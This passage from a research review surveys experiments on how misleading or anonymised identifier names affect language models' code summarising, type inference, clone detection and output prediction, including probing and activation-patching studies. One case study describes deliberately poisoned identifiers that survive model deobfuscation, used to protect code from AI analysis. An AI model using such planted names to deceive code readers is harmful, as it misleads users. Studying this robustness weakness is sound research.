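Shen and colleagues tested whether misleading names do more harm than the loss of good names alone. They changed the matching task so that the model saw a function with two descriptions, the true one and the donor's, and had to pick one. A model that follows the names should pick the donor's description more often when the function carries the donor's names.

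| Model | Original | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |

Removing the original names barely lowered the scores of the three stronger models, while misleading names lowered them by 20 to 25 points. Every error in this test means the model chose the donor's description, so the misleading names must have caused nearly all of that drop. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse with anonymous names and worse still with misleading ones, scoring close to chance.

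With anonymous names, GPT-4o-mini lost 8.6 points on the earlier yes-or-no matching test but none on the choice test. It could still tell which of two descriptions fitted the code better, so its extra errors on the yes-or-no test came at least partly from a higher threshold for answering yes, which is reasonable when code no longer shows its purpose.

The stronger models still chose correctly about three times out of four when every local name pointed to the wrong answer, so the code usually outweighed the names. Because the wrong description came from an unrelated program, however, a reader who followed the code should rarely have found the choice difficult.

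### When the code settles the answer

Names should matter less when a few lines of code are enough to answer the question. Shen and colleagues tested this by asking models for the type of a variable, such as text, number or list. They took 317 variables from 217 Python projects, choosing ones whose type was clear from nearby code. For instance, a variable that is set to `{}` and then used to store values under keys is a dictionary, whatever its name.

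They changed only that variable's name, either to a placeholder or to a real name that misleadingly suggested a different type. With the original names, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B were 82.6% to 90.5% accurate. Renaming changed their accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The only significant difference was that GPT-4o-mini, unexpectedly, was 5.4 points more accurate with misleading names than with placeholders.

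This supports the idea that models rely on names mainly when the code leaves the answer open or makes it hard to find. It isn't conclusive, because the test also changed only one name, while the main experiments changed every local name at once. In addition, many of the variables had simple types that the models nearly always identified, so names could do little to help or hurt.

Two studies of other tasks had broadly similar results. *Generating Planning Feedback for Open-Ended Programming Exercises with LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which models identified the plan behind a student's program. Obscuring the variable names made no significant difference to the performance of GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, but lowered the score of a CodeBERT-based method by around 20%.

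In *Impact of Identifier Names and Syntactic Similarity on LLM-Based Type-4 Clone Detection*, Inoue (2026) gave six models 2,194 pairs of Java methods and asked whether the two methods in each pair did the same thing. The true clones did the same job with differently written code. The F1 score combines the share of true clones a model finds with the share of its "clone" answers that are right.

| Model | F1 with original names | F1 with anonymous names |
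|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Phi-4 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Only Gemma 3 did worse without names. About 61% of the pairs were clones, so a program that always answered "clone" would score 0.76. The two 7B models scored below that both with and without names, so their results are little evidence of how names affect performance. For the stronger models, names were unnecessary and sometimes slightly harmful.

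The harm came mostly from method names. Inoue started from fully anonymous code and restored only the method names. Among pairs that were not clones, this changed 94 of GPT-4.1's answers from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. The 94 pairs had more similar method names on average than the pairs the model kept getting right, so it apparently treated similar names as a sign of similar behaviour. Among true clones, the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Names also tended to have more influence when the two methods looked very different, which is when comparing the code itself is hardest.

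### Names as legitimate evidence

A fair objection is that many of these tests penalise models for using good evidence. People usually describe a function by its purpose, and names are often the best evidence of that purpose. A careful person would also be less sure that a function matched "calculates the monthly payroll" if its names were uninformative. Shen and colleagues accept this objection to their four main tasks, which is why they added the test on types.

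Bagade, Baraya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Variable Name Repair*, tested how well a model can recover a variable's name from the rest of the code. They hid one variable name in each of 200 C++ functions and asked Llama 3.1 8B to restore it. The model gave the exact name in 6.1% of cases, and in 43.1% after training for the task. The first figure is low partly because the scoring required an exact match, and programmers rarely choose the same name as each other. But even the trained model, which could see all the other names, missed more than half. Names therefore seem to add information that is hard to get from the surrounding code.

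The objection is strongest for anonymous names. A lower score there may only show that the task has become harder, and the choice test suggests that the models sometimes handled such names well. The objection also applies, less strongly, to completing code under misleading names. Without the problem description, the function's name is the clearest statement of what the finished function should do. Someone who saw `even_odd_count` above a line that computes an average might reasonably decide that the line was wrong.

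It is much weaker for the choice test, where the model saw the complete code and had to choose the description that fitted it. Trusting names is usually sensible, but here the code was evidence that the names were wrong. Some functions called outside code that the model couldn't see, so a few of the errors may have been reasonable. The hidden code can't explain most of them, though, because the model made almost no errors on the same functions when the names were anonymous.

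Instructions to distrust the names, and training on anonymous code, narrowed the gap in Shen and colleagues' trials without closing it.

### Evidence from newer models

The four chat models in Face/Off's main tests all date from 2024, so they were already old when the paper was published in September 2026. The strongest models are now far more capable, and their scores might fall much less. Results for more recent models are scarce and come from different kinds of test.

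Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found an example in an ordinary request to Gemma 3 27B, a model from 2025. A user had asked it to explain an animation script containing this function:

```javascript
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

Judging by its parameter names, `randomNum(10, 2)` should return a number between 2 and 10. The code picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The names `upper` and `lower` also caused the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` prevented it. Nobody had planted the misleading names, but the researchers were looking for strange behaviour, so the example doesn't show how common such errors are.

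In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify a variable's role, such as keeping a running total or the best value so far, from the internal activity of five models, including the 2026 model Qwen3.5 9B. Replacing the variable's name with a neutral one lowered the classifiers' scores by only 0.6 to 1.7 points out of 100. The models had evidently encoded a good deal about what the variable did, though the other names and the comments remained in the code and may have helped. A model can also encode such information without using it in its answer.

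A model can discount bad names only if it detects them, and some models miss even meaningless ones. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) used standard obfuscation tools to replace names in programs with short meaningless ones. When shown a single method and asked what kind of obfuscation it contained, a Qwen model answered "none" for 28.9% of the methods and an OLMo model did so for 17.9%.

The most direct test of a 2026 model is *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6 with two JavaScript programs. One simulates forces between the points of a graph, and the other finds the shortest path. Guzmán Lorenzo gave the first program wrong names, such as `attraction` for a force that pushes points apart. In readable code, the model noticed and corrected the wrong names.

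He then scrambled the program with an obfuscator, which hid the names in an encoded table, and asked the model to restore readable code. The restored code contained the wrong names in all 12 runs, including nine where the prompt told the model to check them. In 15 of the 17 runs he examined, the model wrote a wrong name in the code but described the operation correctly in a comment or in its explanation. When he asked for a fresh implementation instead, the wrong names appeared in at most one run in five for the first program and in none for the second.

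The correct comments make it unlikely that the model had misunderstood the code. It may have treated the task as recovering the original text, which would make it defensible to keep the original names even if they are wrong. But that explanation fits less well with the runs in which the prompt warned that the names might be deliberately false. The contrast with readable code is less certain than the other results, because Guzmán Lorenzo ran each of those tests only once.

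## Renaming experiments on predicting what code will do

Predicting a program's output is a stricter test of how much a model relies on names than summarising is. The model is given code and an input and must give the exact result, which depends only on those two things. All four versions of the price-adding function return 60 for the list 10, 20, 30, so a model that follows the code correctly will answer 60 whatever the names are. Scoring is also simpler than for summaries, because researchers can run the program and compare its output with the model's answer.

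Names can still help a model reach the right answer. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a Java program that computes a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose two things out of three. The researchers told a model to simulate the program as a compiler would, but it recognised the method name `binomialCoefficient` and used the standard formula instead. This shortcut works when the method does what its name suggests, but it would give the wrong output if the code had a bug.

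Descriptive names also help a model tell variables apart over many steps. A model may therefore score lower after renaming because it can no longer guess the result from the names or because it mixes up the variables. If the new names are misleading, it may also score lower because it relied on them.

### When Names Disappear

In *When Names Disappear*, Le and colleagues tested four models on two sets of Python code. ClassEval contains classes written like ordinary software, and LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming-contest problems.

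The models first summarised the code, and GPT-4o graded every summary, including its own, out of 100. When the names in ClassEval were obscured, GPT-4o's grade for describing whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7. DeepSeek V3's grade fell least, from 87.7 to 76.7. On the contest solutions, no model lost more than 5.6 points, and Llama 4 Maverick gained slightly.

For output prediction, the researchers kept only the more complex programs, 37 classes and 96 contest solutions, and told the models to reason step by step. They renamed the identifiers in four ways:

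- anonymous names, such as `var1`
- look-alike names, made of characters that are hard to tell apart
- names from an unrelated field, such as the medical term `glucagon_d6`
- misleading names, such as `compute_max` in the earlier example.

The table gives Pass@1, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Original | Anonymous | Look-alike | Unrelated field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ClassEval** | | | | | |
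| GPT-4o | 76.6% | 70.2% | 74.7% | 75.1% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.2% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0% | 85.5% | 69.3% | 89.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1% | 83.4% | 72.0% | 79.9% | 80.8% |
| **LiveCodeBench** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
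| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Renaming lowered the score in 31 of the 32 comparisons. Many of the ClassEval differences are small, since one class is worth 2.7 points, but a drop this consistent is unlikely to be chance. It also conflicts with the paper's conclusion that scores on behaviour are "largely invariant".

On the contest programs, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 3 points, compared with 7 for anonymous names and 14 for look-alikes. The small effect of misleading names suggests that the models did not lose accuracy mainly by taking names at face value. Look-alikes were also the most harmful on average in ClassEval. They are no less meaningful than `var1`, but they are much easier to confuse with one another, and a person would struggle with them too. The largest drops therefore probably reflect trouble keeping track of variables more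 than the loss of what the names meant.

### Memorised answers

Le and colleagues suggest another explanation. Benchmark programs and their outputs may appear in a model's training data, and a familiar name could then help the model recall an answer without computing it. To test this, they had GPT-4o write new inputs whose correct outputs differed from those in the benchmark, then counted how often a model still gave the old output.

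On the contest programs with original names, GPT-4o gave the old output in 13 cases and Llama 4 Maverick in 9. With look-alike names, each did so in 5 cases, and with misleading names, GPT-4o did so in 2 and Llama 4 Maverick in 3. This is reasonable evidence that the models had memorised some answers and that the names helped them recall those answers. However, a few of the matches could have occurred without memorisation, if the new input resembled the old one and the model overlooked the difference.

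Memorisation also can't explain all the losses. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on the contest programs, yet look-alike names lowered its score there by 7.5 points. A more direct test would measure how much renaming lowers scores on old and new inputs separately. If recalled answers were the main cause, renaming should do much less harm on inputs the model has never seen.

Le and colleagues released the renamed classes as a benchmark called ClassEval-Obf, intended to measure more fairly whether models can follow code. Renaming makes a memorised answer harder to recall, but a model might still recognise the structure of a program it has seen. The look-alike names also add a difficulty unrelated to memorisation. Le and colleagues recommend that benchmarks combine renaming with new inputs, which address memorisation more directly.

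### Names, comments and step-by-step reasoning

Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, tested 17 chat models on 1,279 output-prediction questions. Of these, 800 come from CRUXEval, a set of short synthetic Python functions all named `f`. The other 479 use LiveCodeBench solutions, whose function names, such as `minimumCost`, describe the task. In the main test, the models answered without writing out any reasoning.

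Anonymous names lowered average accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on CRUXEval and by 8.2 on LiveCodeBench. Lam and colleagues attribute the difference to function names, which were already meaningless in CRUXEval. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, but this explanation fits the Face/Off experiments, where changing the function's name harmed summaries more than changing any other single name.

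Some of the most accurate models lost the most. On LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by 16.8 points from 73.8%, and DeepSeek V3 by 16.4 points from 67.8%, while Llama 3.3 70B fell by only 1.4 points from 48.5%. Perhaps the stronger models had learned more about what well-known contest functions return, so recognising the name helped them more. When DeepSeek V3 reasoned step by step in Le and colleagues' experiment, anonymous names lowered its score on contest programs by less than one point. The two tests used different selections of programs, but the contrast suggests that a model depends on names more when it has to answer at once.

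The misleading material in CodeCrash is made up of false comments, false messages in print statements, and hints that point to a wrong answer; it doesn't include misleading names. A false comment might state that the program never puts anything into a certain variable. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models answered directly.

| Change to the code | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
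|---|---|---|
| Anonymous names | −2.4 | −8.2 |
| Misleading comments | −12.0 | −16.0 |
| Misleading print statements | −12.3 | −15.0 |
| False hints | −7.1 | −17.8 |

The added text did more harm than renaming, but this doesn't show that models rely more on comments than on names, because the comments were false and the anonymous names were only uninformative. A fair comparison would need names as misleading as the comments.

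Step-by-step reasoning made the models much more accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy on the unmodified code rose from 68.8% to 91.8%. Lam and colleagues also tested reasoning on code that combined anonymous names, needlessly complicated conditions and junk code that has no effect on the result. On this code, the models lost an average of 24.6% of their original accuracy without reasoning and 14.6% with it. GPT-4o lost only 4.9% with reasoning. The study didn't measure how reasoning changed the effect of names alone.

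Reasoning also introduced new errors because models sometimes included the false print messages in their working. With reasoning, the loss from those messages grew from 33% to 43% of original accuracy for Qwen2.5-14B, and from 32% to 42% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The researchers also tested three models trained to reason at length before answering: o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Their scores fell by no more than two percentage points under the combination of changes, so anonymous names alone probably had very little effect on their scores. The models did use more reasoning, though. On LiveCodeBench, QwQ-32B's average reasoning grew from about 1,500 tokens to 2,500.

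False hints affected these models differently. At its high reasoning setting, o3-mini answered every unmodified LiveCodeBench question correctly, but its accuracy fell 28 points when the code contained false hints. DeepSeek-R1 lost less than one point and QwQ-32B lost one, but QwQ-32B produced more than 32,000 tokens on 4 of the 479 questions. In the case that Lam and colleagues analysed, it reached the right answer early, noted that the hint contradicted it, rechecked its work repeatedly, and ended by repeating the word "Hmm". Longer reasoning therefore does not fully protect against misleading text, though a hint about the answer is a much stronger cue than most names.

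### When two functions exchange names

A name can conflict with the code even more sharply if the model has seen it with one meaning countless times and the program gives it another. Python allows this because programmers can reassign the names of built-in functions. Normally `len` measures the length of something and `print` displays it. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, tested models on programs that begin by exchanging two such names, as in this example:

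```python
len, print = print, len

def show_length(word):
    "Show how long a word is"
    len(print(word))
```

Python evaluates the right-hand side of the first line before it assigns anything, so `len` ends up referring to the function that displays a value and `print` to the one that measures length. If `word` is "cat", the inner call `print(word)` returns 3, and the outer `len` displays it. The function matches its description, although the last line looks wrong.

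The usual `print(len(word))` now fails. The inner call `len(word)` displays "cat" and returns `None`, Python's value for no result. The outer `print` then tries to measure the length of `None`, which stops the program with an error.

The researchers built 1,000 such cases from functions on GitHub and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two versions. Like output prediction, this tests whether a model follows the definitions in the code. Every model assigned a higher probability to the familiar, incorrect version. In the OPT and GPT-3 families, the gap generally widened with model size, an example of inverse scaling, in which performance gets worse as models grow. But the CodeGen models showed little change with size, and the larger of two Codex models did better than the smaller.

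The researchers also showed both versions to chat models and asked which was correct. Guessing would score 50%, but two Claude models scored between 10% and 18%, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored below 4%.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) repeated the test with newer models. Small models without built-in reasoning still failed. GPT-4o-mini scored 1.7%, and GPT-4.1-nano scored 2.8%, or 14.4% when told to reason step by step. But DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.0%.

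That is a dramatic improvement, but the researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 on only a tenth of the test, about 100 functions, to save money. Also, the unfamiliar version is always correct, so a model that always chose the odd-looking code would score 100% without understanding the exchange. Likewise, the small models' near-zero scores show a consistent preference for familiar code.

### Familiar symbols with new meanings

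*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea from function names to operators such as `+` and `<`. Its benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, uses a small C-like language. The prompt contains the language's rules in formal notation, and the model predicts the final value of every variable.

One version of the rules exchanges the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` subtracts and `<` means "greater than". Another replaces the familiar symbols with characters from a rare ancient script. The two versions roughly correspond to misleading and anonymous names. Consider this loop:

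```c
int n;
n = 1;
while (n < 5) {
    n = (n + 1);
};
```

Under the usual rules, `n` rises from 1 to 5 and the loop ends. Under the exchanged rules, `n < 5` tests whether `n` is greater than 5. That is false from the start, so the loop never runs and `n` remains 1.

The table gives the share of correct answers on 162 short programs adapted from code written by people. Random strings replaced the variable names in these programs, so the names couldn't help.

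| Model | Usual meanings | New symbols | Exchanged meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 78% | 38% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 93% | 72% | 21% |
| QwQ-32B | 98% | 82% | 71% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 97% |

Every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with exchanged meanings than with new symbols. The models evidently had trouble setting aside a meaning they already knew. Unfamiliarity alone can't explain the result, since the new symbols were far less familiar. Most of the models matched individual rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly, so they could read the rules themselves.

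Step-by-step reasoning did not help the weaker models with this conflict. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 26% to 78% under the usual rules but lowered it from 6% to 2% under the exchanged rules. A model that reads `+` as addition at each step will repeat the mistake throughout its reasoning. Writing the rules in a more detailed notation lowered QwQ-32B's score with exchanged meanings from 71% to 7% but raised o3-mini's from 41% to 63%.

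Even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, struggled with long programs. On automatically generated code with a median length of 794 lines, it scored 69% with the usual meanings, 49% with new symbols and 26% with exchanged meanings.

Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, checked whether the models failed simply because the task was too long. They asked only whether a program would finish or stop with an error, and which rule caused any error. Swapping the meanings of `/` and `*` can still change the answer, because `i / 0` becomes a harmless multiplication and `i * 0` becomes a division by zero. The open models they tested still did especially poorly when the symbols had new meanings, so long calculations can't be the whole explanation.

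Operators are an extreme case because `+` means addition in almost all the code a model has seen, whereas a name like `process` can mean many things. The results therefore probably overstate how strongly the usual meaning of an ordinary function name would affect a model's predictions.

### How far reasoning models have closed the gap

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested more recent models than those above. They replaced the identifiers in CRUXEval with names drawn at random from popular Python projects, favouring common ones. The new names were ordinary words that usually didn't fit the code, but they weren't chosen to suggest a particular wrong behaviour. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.4%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 99.2% to about 76%.

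Other tests in the same study suggest that GPT-5.2's result does not reflect a heavy dependence on names. The model's score fell about as much when the researchers rewrote the code in other ways, such as swapping operands or adding code that never runs. It also fell to 79.6% when they changed only the program's input, while the scores of Gemini 3 Pro and the small GPT-5 Nano barely dropped.

GPT-5.2 may have memorised the answers to CRUXEval, which had been public since 2024. That would explain why it was nearly perfect on the published questions and much worse on slight variations. Spiess and colleagues also used the default options for each commercial model, so GPT-5.2 may have done little reasoning before it answered, which could have contributed to its fall of 23 points. In either case, the fall isn't a good measure of how much the model needs names.

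Gemini 3 Pro's result shows that unhelpful variable names barely affect a strong model on short programs. The test doesn't cover the loss of descriptive function names, because CRUXEval functions have none. Together with the reasoning models' small losses in CodeCrash, the result suggests that a model that works through self-contained code step by step depends little on good names.

The evidence on misleading names is weaker because the output-prediction tests that used them involved older or smaller models. In the comparison with students, a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, scored 12 points lower with misleading names but no lower with anonymous ones. Le and colleagues also tested versions of the same functions with rearranged control flow. The model scored 57.0% on these and 51.8% on the misleadingly named versions. The students did worse on the rearranged versions (34.2%)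 than on the misleadingly named ones (38.0%), though Nguyen and colleagues' sample was too small to support a firm conclusion about that difference.

The models' confidence was not a reliable sign of error either. On 50 other problems, Le and colleagues compared the models' confidence in wrong answers under anonymous and misleading names. They measured confidence by the probability a model gave to its own words. Misleading names lowered average confidence on 26 problems and raised it on 24.

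Accuracy also can't show how a model reached a correct answer when a name in the code is false. The model may have ignored the name, or it may have considered it and then rejected it. Researchers can investigate which happened only by measuring or altering the activity inside the model.

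## Measurements inside the model when names and code disagree

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer updates. Anyone with the model's weights can record these numbers or change them while the model runs. Outside researchers can't do this with closed commercial models, so most of the evidence below comes from open models with one to twelve billion parameters.

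### Reading activity with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about the input from the activations alone. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model encodes the fact that `total` accumulates a sum in the price-adding function. They run many programs through the model and record the activations at variables that accumulate values and at variables that don't. Then they fit weights that separate the two groups. The probe's score for a variable is

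$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. If each list had only two numbers, a probe with weights (1, −1) and no constant would give a score of 3 to activations of (4, 1) and −2 to activations of (1, 3). The researcher then tests the probe on variables that it did not train on.

If the probe does well, the information is present in the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, warns against concluding more than that. The probe may rely on something that merely tends to accompany the property, such as the name `total`. A complicated probe can also fit noise, which researchers can check by training it on random labels. Even if the probe finds the right information, later layers may never use it, because activations can contain leftovers from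 earlier processing.

### What a variable does

The classifiers that Vasson and colleagues used to identify variables' roles were probes. They covered eleven roles from research on the psychology of programming, three of which appear in this loop:

```python
count = 0
total = 0
best = prices[0]
for price in prices:
    count = count + 1
    total = total + price
    best = max(best, price)
```

The variable `count` is a stepper, which moves through predictable values. `total` is a gatherer, which combines values from the data, and `best` is a most-wanted holder, which keeps the best value so far. A probe can't separate `count` from `total` just by detecting addition, because the code adds to both.

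Software assigned the roles in about 127,000 files. A person checked 660 variables, a sample that deliberately included likely mistakes, and agreed with 86% of the roles the software had assigned. The software missed about a third of the roles the person found.

For the main test, the researchers paired each variable that had a role with a similar one that didn't. Models process code from left to right, so at the first `total` in `total = total + price`, a model hasn't yet processed the addition. The researchers therefore inserted another mention of the variable after the statement and recorded the activations there.

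They scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen variable with the role gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, counting ties as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_+ = s_-)$$

For example, suppose the probe gives scores of 5 and 2 to two variables that have the role, and 3 and 1 to two that don't. The variable with the role scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the probe's AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

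The probes' average AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.913 in all five models. On a separate set of 100 pairs per role, switching to neutral names lowered the probes' scores by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, to between 0.878 and 0.887. On the same pairs, a classifier given only the variable's name fell from 0.602 to 0.492, which is no better than guessing. Another classifier, given only the text of the code, scored 0.723 after renaming. The activations therefore contained more information about the variable's behaviour than these simple classifiers could get from the text.

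Another test changed what the variable did but kept its name. For example, replacing `total = total + price` with `total = price` turns a gatherer into a variable that only holds the latest value. Across 1,698 such edits, the probes scored the original above the edited version 81% to 88% of the time. But the scores often stayed above cutoffs fixed in advance, so the probes still assigned the old role to 68% to 71% of the edited variables. The unchanged names and surrounding code may have kept those scores high, so the probes don't measure behaviour alone.

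### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Vasson and colleagues also looked for signs that models use role information when they write code. They altered activity linked to particular roles while three Gemma models solved short programming problems. In Gemma 3 12B, removing this activity eliminated the role from 131 of 187 solutions, but only 15 of those 131 passed the tests. Removing randomly chosen activity produced working solutions without the role at a similar rate, so much of the effect may have been general damage to the model.

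This leaves the question open. As Barez and colleagues point out, removing information can disturb other things the model needs, and a model may hold the same information in several places.

Asking models directly about variables' roles worked less well than probing. After seeing a definition and eight examples, Gemma 3 27B, the best of twelve models, was 72.1% accurate at judging whether a variable had a given role, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on five smaller models were about 83% accurate on the pairs used in the renaming test, before any renaming. The comparison is loose because the test sets differed and the probes were trained on thousands of examples. Still, it fits the idea that a model's activations can contain information that its answers don't reflect.

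### Tracing a conflict with activation patching

Activation patching tests whether activity at a particular place in the model affects its answer. For example, suppose a function called `is_even` returns `n % 2 == 0`, and a second version differs only in being called `is_odd`. Both return True for 4, but a model that relies on the name may answer False for the second. A researcher runs the model on both versions and records the activations, then reruns it on the `is_odd` version, replacing the activations at one token in one layer with those from the `is_even` run. If the answer moves towards True, the activity at that place helped cause the difference.

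The usual measure is a recovery score. Let $m$ be the model's preference for True over False, measured as the difference between the scores it gives the two answers. Then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{odd}}}{m_{\text{even}} - m_{\text{odd}}}$$

If $m$ is 3 in the `is_even` run, −1 in the `is_odd` run and 2 after the patch, the recovery is 3/4, or 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change $m$, and 1 means it reproduced the whole difference between the two runs.

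*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 45 triplets of short Python snippets. In the first snippet of each triplet, the code agreed with its cues (its names and comments). The second had a changed cue, such as "odd" in place of "even", and the third had changed code, such as `1` in place of `0`. Each replacement had the same number of tokens as the original, so the researchers could match positions between runs.

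They first asked four open models to predict each snippet's output. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Cue and code agree | Cue changed | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

When names and comments conflicted with the code, accuracy fell by 39.7 percentage points on average. Many of the wrong answers were the ones the names and comments suggested, and these made up as much as 49% of all answers in some conditions. The size of the drop is a poor guide to the effect in ordinary code, because the researchers kept a pair of snippets only if it misled at least one of the four models. They also combined names with comments, so the results don't isolate the effect of names.

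The second task was to write three tests for each function. Between 18% and 42% of the expected values in these tests followed the misleading cue. Up to 15% couldn't reveal the conflict. For example, if a comment describes a function as doubling a number but the code squares it, the expected value for the input 2 is 4 either way.

Abdelsalam and colleagues count a test as wrong if the code fails it. But a test should check what the programmer intended, and the name or comment may be the best evidence of that. If the name `is_odd` is right and the code is wrong, a test that expects `is_odd(4)` to return False would expose the bug. Following the name or comment is therefore easier to defend when writing tests than when predicting output.

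### Where in the network the conflict appears

The researchers patched one position and one layer at a time. For each kind of position, the table shows the layer where patching had the most effect and the median recovery at that layer. Qwen2.5 has 28 layers and the other models have 32.

| Position of the patch | Layer, predicting output | Recovery | Layer, writing tests | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
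| The changed cue or code | about 2 | 1.01 | about 2 | 1.01 |
| Other influential tokens in the prompt | 10–11 | 0.52 | 8–10 | 0.54 |
| Tokens of the test written so far | – | – | 11–13 | 0.54 |
| Last token before the answer | 23–26 | 1.00 | final layer | 1.00 |

The scores close to 1 are unsurprising. Patching the changed word in an early layer is almost the same as changing the word back, and by the late layers the last token holds most of the information that determines the answer.

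The middle layers are more informative. Only a few tokens there had a substantial effect, typically one per run. When the researchers changed "even" to "odd" in one snippet for Qwen2.5, the cue had a strong effect first at the changed word and later at the `0` in the code's evenness test. The misleading cue was therefore affecting how the model processed the code before the model produced its answer.

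Patching shows where the cue's influence is strong enough to change the answer, but not how the model combines the cue with the code. Barez and colleagues caution that finding a location doesn't explain the mechanism, because the same information can pass through many parts of a network. The experiment also didn't test whether a model that answered False had computed at some point that the code returns True.

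### Restoring correct answers after renaming

In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2024) tested whether a model retains the ability to predict types even when renaming makes it answer wrongly. They asked two StarCoderBase models to fill in a variable's type, then edited each program without changing its behaviour until the model got the type wrong. In one file, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the smaller model's answer from the correct `dict`, Python's dictionary type, to `Repository`.

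The researchers then averaged the difference in activations between the original and edited programs, and added this average to the model's activations on new programs it was getting wrong. This is called steering. When the edits had renamed classes and other types in Python, steering corrected the smaller model's answer in 90% of cases, compared with 10% for a random change to the activations. Differences computed from TypeScript worked almost as well on Python, so steering probably wasn't just adding the name of a common type.

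Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models had a working method for predicting types, but renaming stopped them from using it. This is plausible when the edits renamed types. But when the edits renamed variables, steering corrected only 24% of the errors, compared with 17% for a random change. Either those errors have a different cause or steering can't reverse them.

### Correct comments beside wrong names

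In Guzmán Lorenzo's case study of scrambled JavaScript, Claude Opus 4.6 often kept the name `attraction` for a repulsive force that it described correctly in a comment. This is the clearest sign that a model can understand an operation and still keep a wrong name, though it comes from the model's outputs rather than its activations.

Telling the model to verify the names raised its average response time from 36.6 to 52.6 seconds but didn't remove the wrong names. Asking for something other than a restoration worked better. The table shows how many of five runs kept each wrong name in the physics program, where `amplification` stood for damping.

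| Request | `attraction` kept | `amplification` kept |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the code | 5 | 5 |
| Rewrite it with correct names | 4 | 3 |
| Write a fresh implementation | 1 | 0 |

The fresh versions used the same main formulas and constants as the restored ones, so the model hadn't avoided the wrong names by writing a different program. With the middle request, the model used the correct names in every run but often left the wrong ones in the code too.

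The model also kept implausible wrong names. It kept `combustion` for repulsion and, in the pathfinding program, `invoice` for an estimate of distance, each in five runs out of five. But it corrected the names when every label in the physics program came from engineering. Guzmán Lorenzo suggests that the model checks whether the whole set of names belongs to another field, but other consistent sets of names gave mixed results.

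This evidence is narrow. One author designed the two programs, ran the tests and scored the results, with three to six runs for most conditions. He also operates a website whose code he protected with this kind of false naming. He counted the correct descriptions beside wrong names by reading the outputs himself, knowing which names were false. The counts of surviving names are more reliable because a program produced them. Another model checked 20 of the program's results and agreed with 17. In the other three, the program had missed a wrong name.

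### Understanding the code and following the name

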